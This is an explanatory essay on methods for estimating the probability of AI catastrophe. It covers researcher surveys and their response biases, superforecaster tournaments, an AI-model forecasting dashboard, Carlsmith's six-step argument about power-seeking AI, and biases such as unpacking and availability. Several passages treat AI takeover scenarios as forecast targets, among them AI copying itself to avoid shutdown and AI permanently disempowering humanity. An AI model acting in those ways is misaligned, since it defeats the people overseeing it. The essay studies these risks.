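| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |

Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction through AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate for loss of control is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the result shows that naming a cause affects even specialists' estimates.

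The fourth survey appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%. The doubling overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them say 10% or more. Across the three wordings, 51% did, compared with between 37.8% and 51.4% in 2023, depending on the wording.

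The publication date can mislead too. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, 19 months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the higher median can't be a reaction to the break-in.

AI researchers appear less worried in other surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers 296 researchers who had presented at two of the same conferences. Their median probability that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", with extinction as the example, was 2%. Portfolio also describes a study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Someone can take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about deepfakes, so this result is consistent with a median of 10%.

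### Who replies to an invitation

Ten percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey took part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a response rate of 21% for the first survey, so the rate has roughly halved in eight years. Low participation biases the median if worry about AI makes people more or less willing to answer, but not if they ignore the invitation for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a full inbox.

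The size of the bias is easy to calculate. Call a researcher worried if she would answer 10% or more. Then:

odds that a respondent is worried = odds that an invited researcher is worried × (response rate of the worried / response rate of the others)

In the latest survey, 51% of respondents were worried, which is odds of 1.04. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others (15% against 7.5%), the odds among everyone invited would be half that, 0.52. Only 34% of those invited would then be worried, and the true median would be below 10%. If worried researchers were instead half as likely to reply, 68% of those invited would be worried, and the survey would have understated their alarm.

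Expert surveys could overstate or understate the risk of extinction, depending on who responds. Worried people may answer a survey to raise the alarm, while people who find the subject silly may ignore it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Their optimism could push the extinction figure up or down, since a researcher who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more to hope for and more to fear.

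Self-selection bias should be smaller when most of the survey concerns something else. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to fold laundry or write a hit song, so a researcher with no opinion on extinction still has a reason to take part. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and its mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to a change in wording, the use of answer bands and more than two years of AI progress.

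In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace complains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys. AI Impacts could cheaply test whether worried researchers are more likely to reply by offering a few hundred nonrespondents a generous payment to answer only the extinction question. If their median was also 10%, worry would probably have little effect on who replies.

The survey also probably reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, which Portfolio reports are publishing less and less at these conferences. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. If that difference holds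 more widely, adding company staff would probably raise the survey's figures.

Surveys also differ in whom they count as an expert. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 24 AI risks accepted people with either two years in a relevant job, including jobs at policy think tanks and governance organizations, or three substantive research contributions. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team tracked, 163 completed the survey. Many people who qualify this way study the harms of AI for a living, and few people who think AI is harmless would choose that career. Most of the AI Impacts respondents work on AI itself, and people who think AI is likely to end the world may avoid that work. The two definitions may therefore bias the answers in opposite directions, even if everyone invited replies.

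### Superforecasters and experts in one tournament

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute compared them with experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

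Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, explains how it tried to reward good work. It gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. For forecasts beyond 2030, whose outcomes it could not wait for, it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. The medians for AI, with "experts" here meaning the 30 or so AI specialists, were:

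| Deadline | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

Catastrophe has the same meaning as in LEAP's question, and extinction includes any fall in the human population below 5,000. The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'.

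Debate barely narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the payments offered for persuading others. The format may be partly to blame. One participant wrote in the comments that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

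The experts were an unusual sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement suggested that the experts who stayed could be expected to give high probabilities, because a scientist who spends months debating catastrophic risks with strangers is probably more open to unorthodox ideas than her colleagues, whereas superforecasters enter tournaments routinely. The institute could test this by recruiting academics from unrelated fields, who would have to be equally willing to do something unusual.

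Superforecasters may lean the other way. They are a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, and they may share a habit of expecting little to change. Reciprocal scoring can't correct for this. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the other superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring also penalises anyone who is right about something the others have missed.

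The scores are weak evidence for lower estimates. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the superforecasters' median, but that group had only five people.

The two groups disagree about more than when powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or to transform the economy as deeply, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold. They were closer on what to do. Given an imaginary $10,000 to spend on preventing extinction, both groups put the largest share toward reducing AI risk.

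### Looking for an event that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in the project with 22 people that Karger described. Opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would bring them closer. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in 2024. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the 11 concerned participants. The organisers picked the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how opinion divides among experts in general.

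Both groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

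Participants also proposed near-term events and worked out how each would change their beliefs. One of the best was an independent finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off. The institute expected that learning whether this would happen would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents by about 1.2 points.

An example with invented numbers shows why the gain is so small. Suppose the concerned group puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The concerned group thinks a certain event is 40% likely, and would move to 26% if it happened and 16% if it didn't. The sceptics think the event is 20% likely, and would move to 0.5% if it happened and 0.025% if it didn't. If the event's true chance is 30%, halfway between the two views, the concerned group will end up at 19% on average and the sceptics at 0.17%. The gap between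 the groups shrinks from 19.9 percentage points to 18.8.

If both groups had given the event the same probability, the gap would not have shrunk on average. A consistent person's current belief is already the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later, so she can't expect the evidence to move her in a particular direction. A question brings two such groups closer, on average, only if they disagree about what will happen soon, and they mostly don't. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noted that the most and least worried forecasters in the earlier tournament had agreed surprisingly well on 45 short-range indicators.

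In the illustration, the event would widen the gap to 25.5 points, because it would alarm both groups. The sceptics would still have learned a great deal, since their odds would have risen about fourfold.

Most of the disagreement concerns the more distant future. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

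The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and they trusted long theoretical arguments more. No event before 2030 is likely to prove either starting point wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the most informative events for each group was a change of mind among its own peers. That suggests people's estimates depend partly on what their peers think. If so, a hundred answers from one community contain less information than the same number from people who don't know each other.

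### The public

Most members of the public know less about AI than researchers do, but they are easier to sample. A polling company can question people who have signed up to take surveys on any topic, then weight the answers to match the population. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely.

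Nobody can turn that result into a probability, because "somewhat likely" may mean 60% to one person and 5% to another. The college graduates' two medians for extinction caused by AI were 2% and 1 in 30 million, and most people would call both "unlikely".

Portfolio reports that the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. Yet in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Answers like these help predict which policies voters will support, but they are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because many respondents will be thinking about the question for the first time and will spend less than a minute on it.

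### AI models as forecasters

AI models are the newest respondents and by far the cheapest. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the dashboard of AI-generated forecasts that Harford discussed. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At the launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

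| Deadline | AIRO, AI catastrophe | LEAP experts, AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is normally the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was far below them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

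Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reported figures from about two weeks after the launch. The probability of an AI catastrophe was still below 0.5% for 2030 but had fallen below 5% for 2050. The probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was still 8.5%. With only four models, such a drop could result from a lower forecast by one of the middle two or from a change of model. Chance also plays a part. When Kauk asked each model the same question five times, differences between runs of the same model accounted for nearly half of the variation among single answers. AIRO's models may be steadier because they do research first, but a fall of about a percentage point in two weeks is no reason to think that the world has become safer.

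The case for taking AIRO seriously is based on accuracy in short-range forecasting. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test in which people and models forecast the same events. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. The best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems built by forecasting companies, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

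Skill at forecasting elections and prices may not carry over to AI catastrophe. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.73% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and AIRO's 6% is about eight times as high. Four years of AI progress may account for some of the difference. But two sets of forecasters can predict next month's events equally well and still give probabilities for 2050 that differ several-fold, so equal scores on ForecastBench don't show which figure is more accurate.

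Good forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. Starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works well in most fields, but it may fail in one that changes this fast. Some experts see no special problem, because all measures of AI capability tend to rise together, so a string of misses may amount to one large mistake of the kind even good forecasters make. If these experts are wrong and forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, AIRO will tend to expect powerful AI too late and may understate the near-term risk.

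AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. The models first predict how high the best AI system will score on the capabilities index six months later, and their median for March 2027 was 176. They then forecast catastrophe again, assuming a higher score, at the 75th percentile of their predictions. This made their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 1.42 times as high, enough to raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

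That factor may be unreliable. The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement, and that models were probably still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. They also said that a model told to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast raises all its AI estimates without working out what would follow. The factor of 1.42 could be the same kind of adjustment. The institute is preparing a better test of conditional forecasting.

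### Models that have read the polls

Models learn from the same articles and surveys that people read, and the ones in AIRO look up more before they answer. Kauk's results suggest that what models learn from these sources strongly affects their forecasts. He asked models the general AI Impacts question, word for word, without web access. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of AI researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models' answers more likely reflect their training data, including published polls, and choices that companies made when they trained the models to behave well, so their close agreement is less impressive than it would be if they had reached their answers independently. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

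Some of the pattern is harder to explain as models echoing what people write. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models might understand the danger better, or they might have absorbed more of what worried people write about AI. The link with price doesn't show which explanation is right. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but the newer models' estimates were closer together, which Kauk says could come from shared training data or similar training methods.

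It would be a mistake to treat AIRO's forecast as independent of the surveys, because each can influence the other. A model that searches for the probability of an AI catastrophe can easily find LEAP's 2%, the AI Impacts medians and Hinton's 10%. Experts can now read AIRO's 6% before they fill in the next survey, and the models can find that survey's results a week later. AIRO and the surveys would then seem to confirm each other.

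Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers leave published ones out of the training data. That would be expensive, but the Forecasting Research Institute could measure part of the influence of published estimates now by running AIRO twice each week, once with ordinary web search and once with all published probabilities of AI catastrophe removed from the results. If the second run gave 3% where the first gave 6%, half of the 6% would depend on other people's estimates.

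## Breaking a scenario into steps and pathways

A forecaster who builds a probability from its parts has less need to rely on someone else's overall estimate. She can list the steps that must all happen for one scenario to end in catastrophe and multiply their probabilities. Or she can list different pathways to catastrophe and add their probabilities, subtracting any overlap. Both calculations are sound, but people misjudge the parts in ways that tend to make the total too low when they multiply steps and too high when they add pathways.

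For a chain of three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every step after the first is a conditional forecast, so the forecaster has to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have happened. Most disputes about these chains of steps are about how well people do this.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of steps for AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems with faulty objectives will permanently take power from nearly all humans by 2070. He counts this as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Unlike the event in LEAP's question, his does not require anyone to die.

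| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
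| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, so a critic can object to one step without rejecting the rest. For example, he puts the fifth step at only 40% because $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still very far from the defeat of humanity.

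The product is sensitive to small changes in the steps. Raising every step by ten points (with the last stopping at 100%) gives 12.7%, while lowering every step by ten points gives 1.6%. Two people could therefore stay within ten points of Carlsmith on every step and still reach final estimates that differ eightfold. The same increase has a larger effect on a lower step: adding ten points to a 40% step raises the product by a quarter, while adding ten to the 80% step raises it by an eighth. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are salient to him at the time.

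In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new values for the steps. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. That estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking AI, so it doesn't show whether his probability for the original event has changed again.

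### Whether long chains force the answer down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for one way of reaching a low probability by splitting an event into stages. In the usual example, from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and multiplied those chances to get 2%. Trump won, though his win alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong. But if Trump survived the first three stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should have been well above 50%.

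An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a disaster requires four failures. The world is equally likely to be careful, in which case each failure has a 20% chance, or careless, in which case each has an 80% chance. On its own, each failure is 50% likely, and multiplying the four probabilities gives about 6%. But each failure that happens makes it more likely that the world is careless, and so makes the next failure more likely. Given that the earlier failures have happened, the probabilities are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, and multiplying them gives a chance of disaster of just over 20%.

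In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares objects to the six steps, arguing that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at each step, and so towards 1 in 2ⁿ for a chain of n steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. On a three-step version of the argument, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that he would get a lower figure from the six-step version, and he got 69%. His step probabilities were quick estimates rounded to the nearest 5%, but the total fell even though he was watching for the error.

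Carlsmith's answers don't show the same pattern. He put the three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, almost the same as his six-step chain. If using more steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter chain should have given a noticeably higher figure. But he had spent a long time with the six-step version and knew its result, so this is weak evidence that he avoided the problem.

Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about AI and society. Carlsmith and Soares differ most on the last of the three steps, the chance that badly designed AI, once deployed, disempowers humanity. Carlsmith gives it 20% and Soares 95%. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that tries to kill everyone and kills 50 million people before it is stopped, and he expects the reaction to include research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares accepts that such an event might change minds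 but doubts that it will happen, because an AI's abilities would have to fall in a narrow range for it to do that much damage and then fail.

Carlsmith also defends the method, because some predictions do require many things to happen. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you. Compressing such a prediction into one or two steps hides how unlikely it is. If several steps share a cause, he would make that cause a separate step. In the Trump example, the forecaster would estimate how likely Trump is to be a very effective campaigner, and then how likely he is to win if he is one and if he isn't.

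Carlsmith is less sure that his own steps share a cause. How hard it is to control AI has no obvious connection with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond. He thinks the most plausible link is that Yudkowsky's school of thought may be right about the subject in general. A forecaster who sees that school's first few predictions come true should trust its other predictions more, even if she can't see why they would be true.

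A chain can also miss other routes to the same end. The full probability is

P(all steps happen) + P(at least one step fails) × P(catastrophe anyway)

Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for the second part, which covers cases such as a lab building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. If the worlds outside his chain had a 10% chance of the same catastrophe, the total would be 14.6%, nearly three times his product.

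Chains for good outcomes also omit other ways to reach them. In Soares's example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), controlling AI is fairly easy (75%) and researchers address the problem seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these were not his real numbers; he wanted to show that breaking either outcome into a chain of steps makes it look unlikely. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. If it survived in half of the cases where at least one condition failed, its overall chance would be 61%. Writing both chains is still a good test, because a forecaster who finds both catastrophe and survival unlikely has made a mistake.

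### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Lists of pathways are prone to the opposite error. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. A more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. In their theory each description has some amount of support, s, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

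s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When a forecaster unpacks an event by listing the ways it could happen, the listed parts together usually have more support than the event had alone. Suppose, for illustration, that "an AI catastrophe by 2050" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 49, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 1/50, or 2%. If the forecaster splits the catastrophe into loss of control (0.5), an AI-aided pandemic (0.5), an attack on infrastructure (0.3) and any other route (0.3), its support rises to 1.6 and its judged probability to 1.6/50.6, or about 3.2%, although she has learned nothing new. Unpacking "no AI catastrophe" into the ways things could go well would lower her estimate.

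In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Respondents might have taken the list as a hint that the named causes were common. To rule this out, the experimenters had people take the last digit of their phone number, which was random and so gave no hint, and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

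This effect, unlike the pull towards equal shares, can occur when people judge each part on its own. But later experimenters found that unpacking a category into atypical examples can instead lower its judged probability, so a list of bizarre AI disasters might make catastrophe seem less likely.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed possible futures for Canada and Japan and then judged how likely they were. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes summed to more than 1. Foxes, Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas, were more prone to this than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, even though foxes were generally better forecasters. An open-minded person can see how almost any scenario might come true, and gives each one some probability without lowering the others enough.

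If the outcomes cover every possibility and can't overlap, dividing each answer by the total makes them add up to 100%. If the answers total 150%, for example, an answer of 30% becomes 20%. But this shrinks every answer by the same proportion, even though the forecaster may have inflated only one or two.

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a broader one that contains it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The website Farnam Street quotes the standard example from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and was concerned about discrimination. Most people who read this description think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The same error may help explain why AI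 researchers' median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction through AI advances in general. Writing a scenario as a chain of steps helps forecasters avoid this error, because adding a step can only lower the running product.

### What people forget when the list is short

No list of pathways is complete, and people are bad at allowing for what is missing. Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure back to its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people such a tree for a car that fails to start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, mischief and "all other problems".

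People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Those three causes now belonged under "all other problems", so this group should have assigned it about 47%, but they assigned it only 14%. They gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed, assigning 43% to the battery, compared with 26% in the first group. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

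*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when the experimenters split it in two, but that adding detail throughout the tree had little effect. This is roughly what one would expect when people divide a fixed total, because the shares can't all grow at once.

For AI, the consequences depend on how a survey uses its list. If respondents first give a total and then divide it among loss of control, pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and "other", a short list distorts the shares but doesn't change the total. If the researcher adds up separate answers to get the total, missing pathways make it too low, while unpacking makes it too high. The two errors won't necessarily cancel. The experiment also gives reason to doubt the one or two percentage points Carlsmith added for scenarios outside his chain, although he had considered what some of them might be.

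### Replacing guesses with measurements

Breaking up a scenario also exposes steps that somebody can check. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) does this for one pathway, epidemics that people cause with help from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if LLMs reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If those yearly risks held for ten years, the cumulative risks would be about 3% and 14%.

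The researchers then gave virologists and LLMs the test and found that LLMs had already matched the top team, which the median respondent had expected only after 2030. That step was no longer uncertain, so an expert who had made her 1.5% estimate conditional on it now had a reason to apply that estimate to the present. She could also reasonably question whether the test was a good measure of danger, since models had passed it so much sooner than she expected. But she would then be revising a specific step in her forecast, and others could ask her to defend the change.

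The same experts put the risk at 0.4% if AI companies adopted safeguards and the law required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. A single estimate of the total risk would not have shown how much they expected these two measures to help. To estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from their answers, a forecaster would also need the chance that such an epidemic reaches LEAP's threshold, which is about 8,000 times as many deaths. If one in 200 did, a 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic would become a 0.0075% yearly risk of a catastrophe. The "one in 200" is invented, and there is no record of engineered pandemics from which to estimate it.

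Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general routine for this kind of work. The modeller chooses representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method, and breaks each one into quantities that can be estimated. She estimates those quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, and chooses indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard test). Experts then judge how much a given score would change each quantity. Finally, a computer combines their answers. The core of the model is a product:

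yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds can itself be broken into steps. Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. Each attack must pass four stages, with chances of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, so it succeeds 16.8% of the time. At $2 million per success, the expected damage is about $34 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of passing the hardest stage from 50% to 75%, the expected damage triples to about $101 million. A benchmark that measured only the hardest stage would not capture most of that increase.

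Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, because single numbers would hide how unsure they are. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the method turns their probability estimates into Beta distributions, curves that assign weight to every value between 0 and 1. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer then draws a value for each quantity, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how often the damage exceeds any chosen amount. The simulation doesn't solve the problem Soares raised. If the computer draws each value independently, it will rarely produce a world in which everything goes wrong for the same reason. Carlsmith sampled his own steps in a similar way and noted that this missed some of the correlations.

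Researchers have so far tried the routine mainly on cybercrime, where there are records of attacks and losses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) questioned a panel of cybersecurity experts about one scenario and experimented with using LLMs as estimators to cover more scenarios. One expert reviewed each of the models of attacks without AI. That seems a reasonable start, but Murray and colleagues concede that there is too little data on harm from AI to test such models properly.

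Murray and colleagues also intend the method for loss of control, but it is harder to apply there. Without AI there is no risk of losing control of it, so the starting estimate is zero and experts have nothing to scale up. Experts would have to guess every quantity directly, as Carlsmith did. Murray and colleagues also want to map all possible scenarios, but they accept that nobody can model them all and so choose representative ones. The car experiment suggests that users of such a model will probably forget the scenarios it omits.

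### Reconciling the parts with the whole

A forecaster can guard against these errors by estimating the same event twice. She starts with the whole, say 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. On another day, without looking at that number, she estimates each pathway separately and includes a line for routes she hasn't listed. She assigns every catastrophe to whatever started it, so an AI system that escapes control and then releases a virus counts only as loss of control. The figures here are illustrative:

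| Pathway | First answer | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2% | 1.5% |
| AI-aided pandemic | 1.5% | 1% |
| Attack on infrastructure | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Unlisted routes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Total | 4.2% | 3.5% |

To check her estimate for unlisted routes, which is in the last row, she hides the pandemic row and asks what she would now write in the last one. It should be 1.7%, her original 0.2% plus the hidden 1.5%. If 0.3% still feels about right, her original figure was a token amount, and she raises it. She checks the larger pathways by writing each as a chain of steps. At each step, she asks what she would have learned about the world if the earlier steps had happened. She also writes a second chain for the ways the disaster could be avoided.

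Her parts still add up to 3.5%, while her estimate for the whole is 2%, and how she should reconcile them depends on why they differ. If she was thinking only about loss of control when she wrote 2%, she overlooked the other routes and should move towards 3.5%. If she had all the routes in mind, the extra 1.5 points probably come from unpacking, and she should scale the parts down until they add up to 2%. If she can't tell, a figure in between is reasonable, such as the halfway point in log odds, which is about 2.6%.

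The organisers of a panel can measure the effect of unpacking directly. They ask a random half of the members to estimate the probability of the whole scenario first, and the other half to estimate the probabilities of its parts first. They then compare the two groups' totals, using only the answers members gave before seeing the other question.

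## How vivid examples change which scenarios seem plausible

Some pathways to an AI catastrophe come to mind far more easily than others. This affects which ones a forecaster lists, and it can also affect how likely each one seems to her. Judging how often something happens is hard, so people tend to judge how easily they can think of a case instead. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It leads to availability bias when something other than frequency, such as heavy news coverage, makes an event easy to recall or imagine.

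### Letters, names and causes of death

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with R come to mind more easily than words like "park", and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in another version of the experiment, which is discouraging for forecasting tournaments that rely on prizes. Tversky and Kahneman deliberately picked letters for which people would go wrong if they judged frequency by how easily examples come to mind. Only eight consonants are more common in third place, so someone who always answered "first" would be right about most consonants.

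In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some heard 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for the same error in judgements of real dangers. They told 40 students that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The estimates below are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

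| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 |
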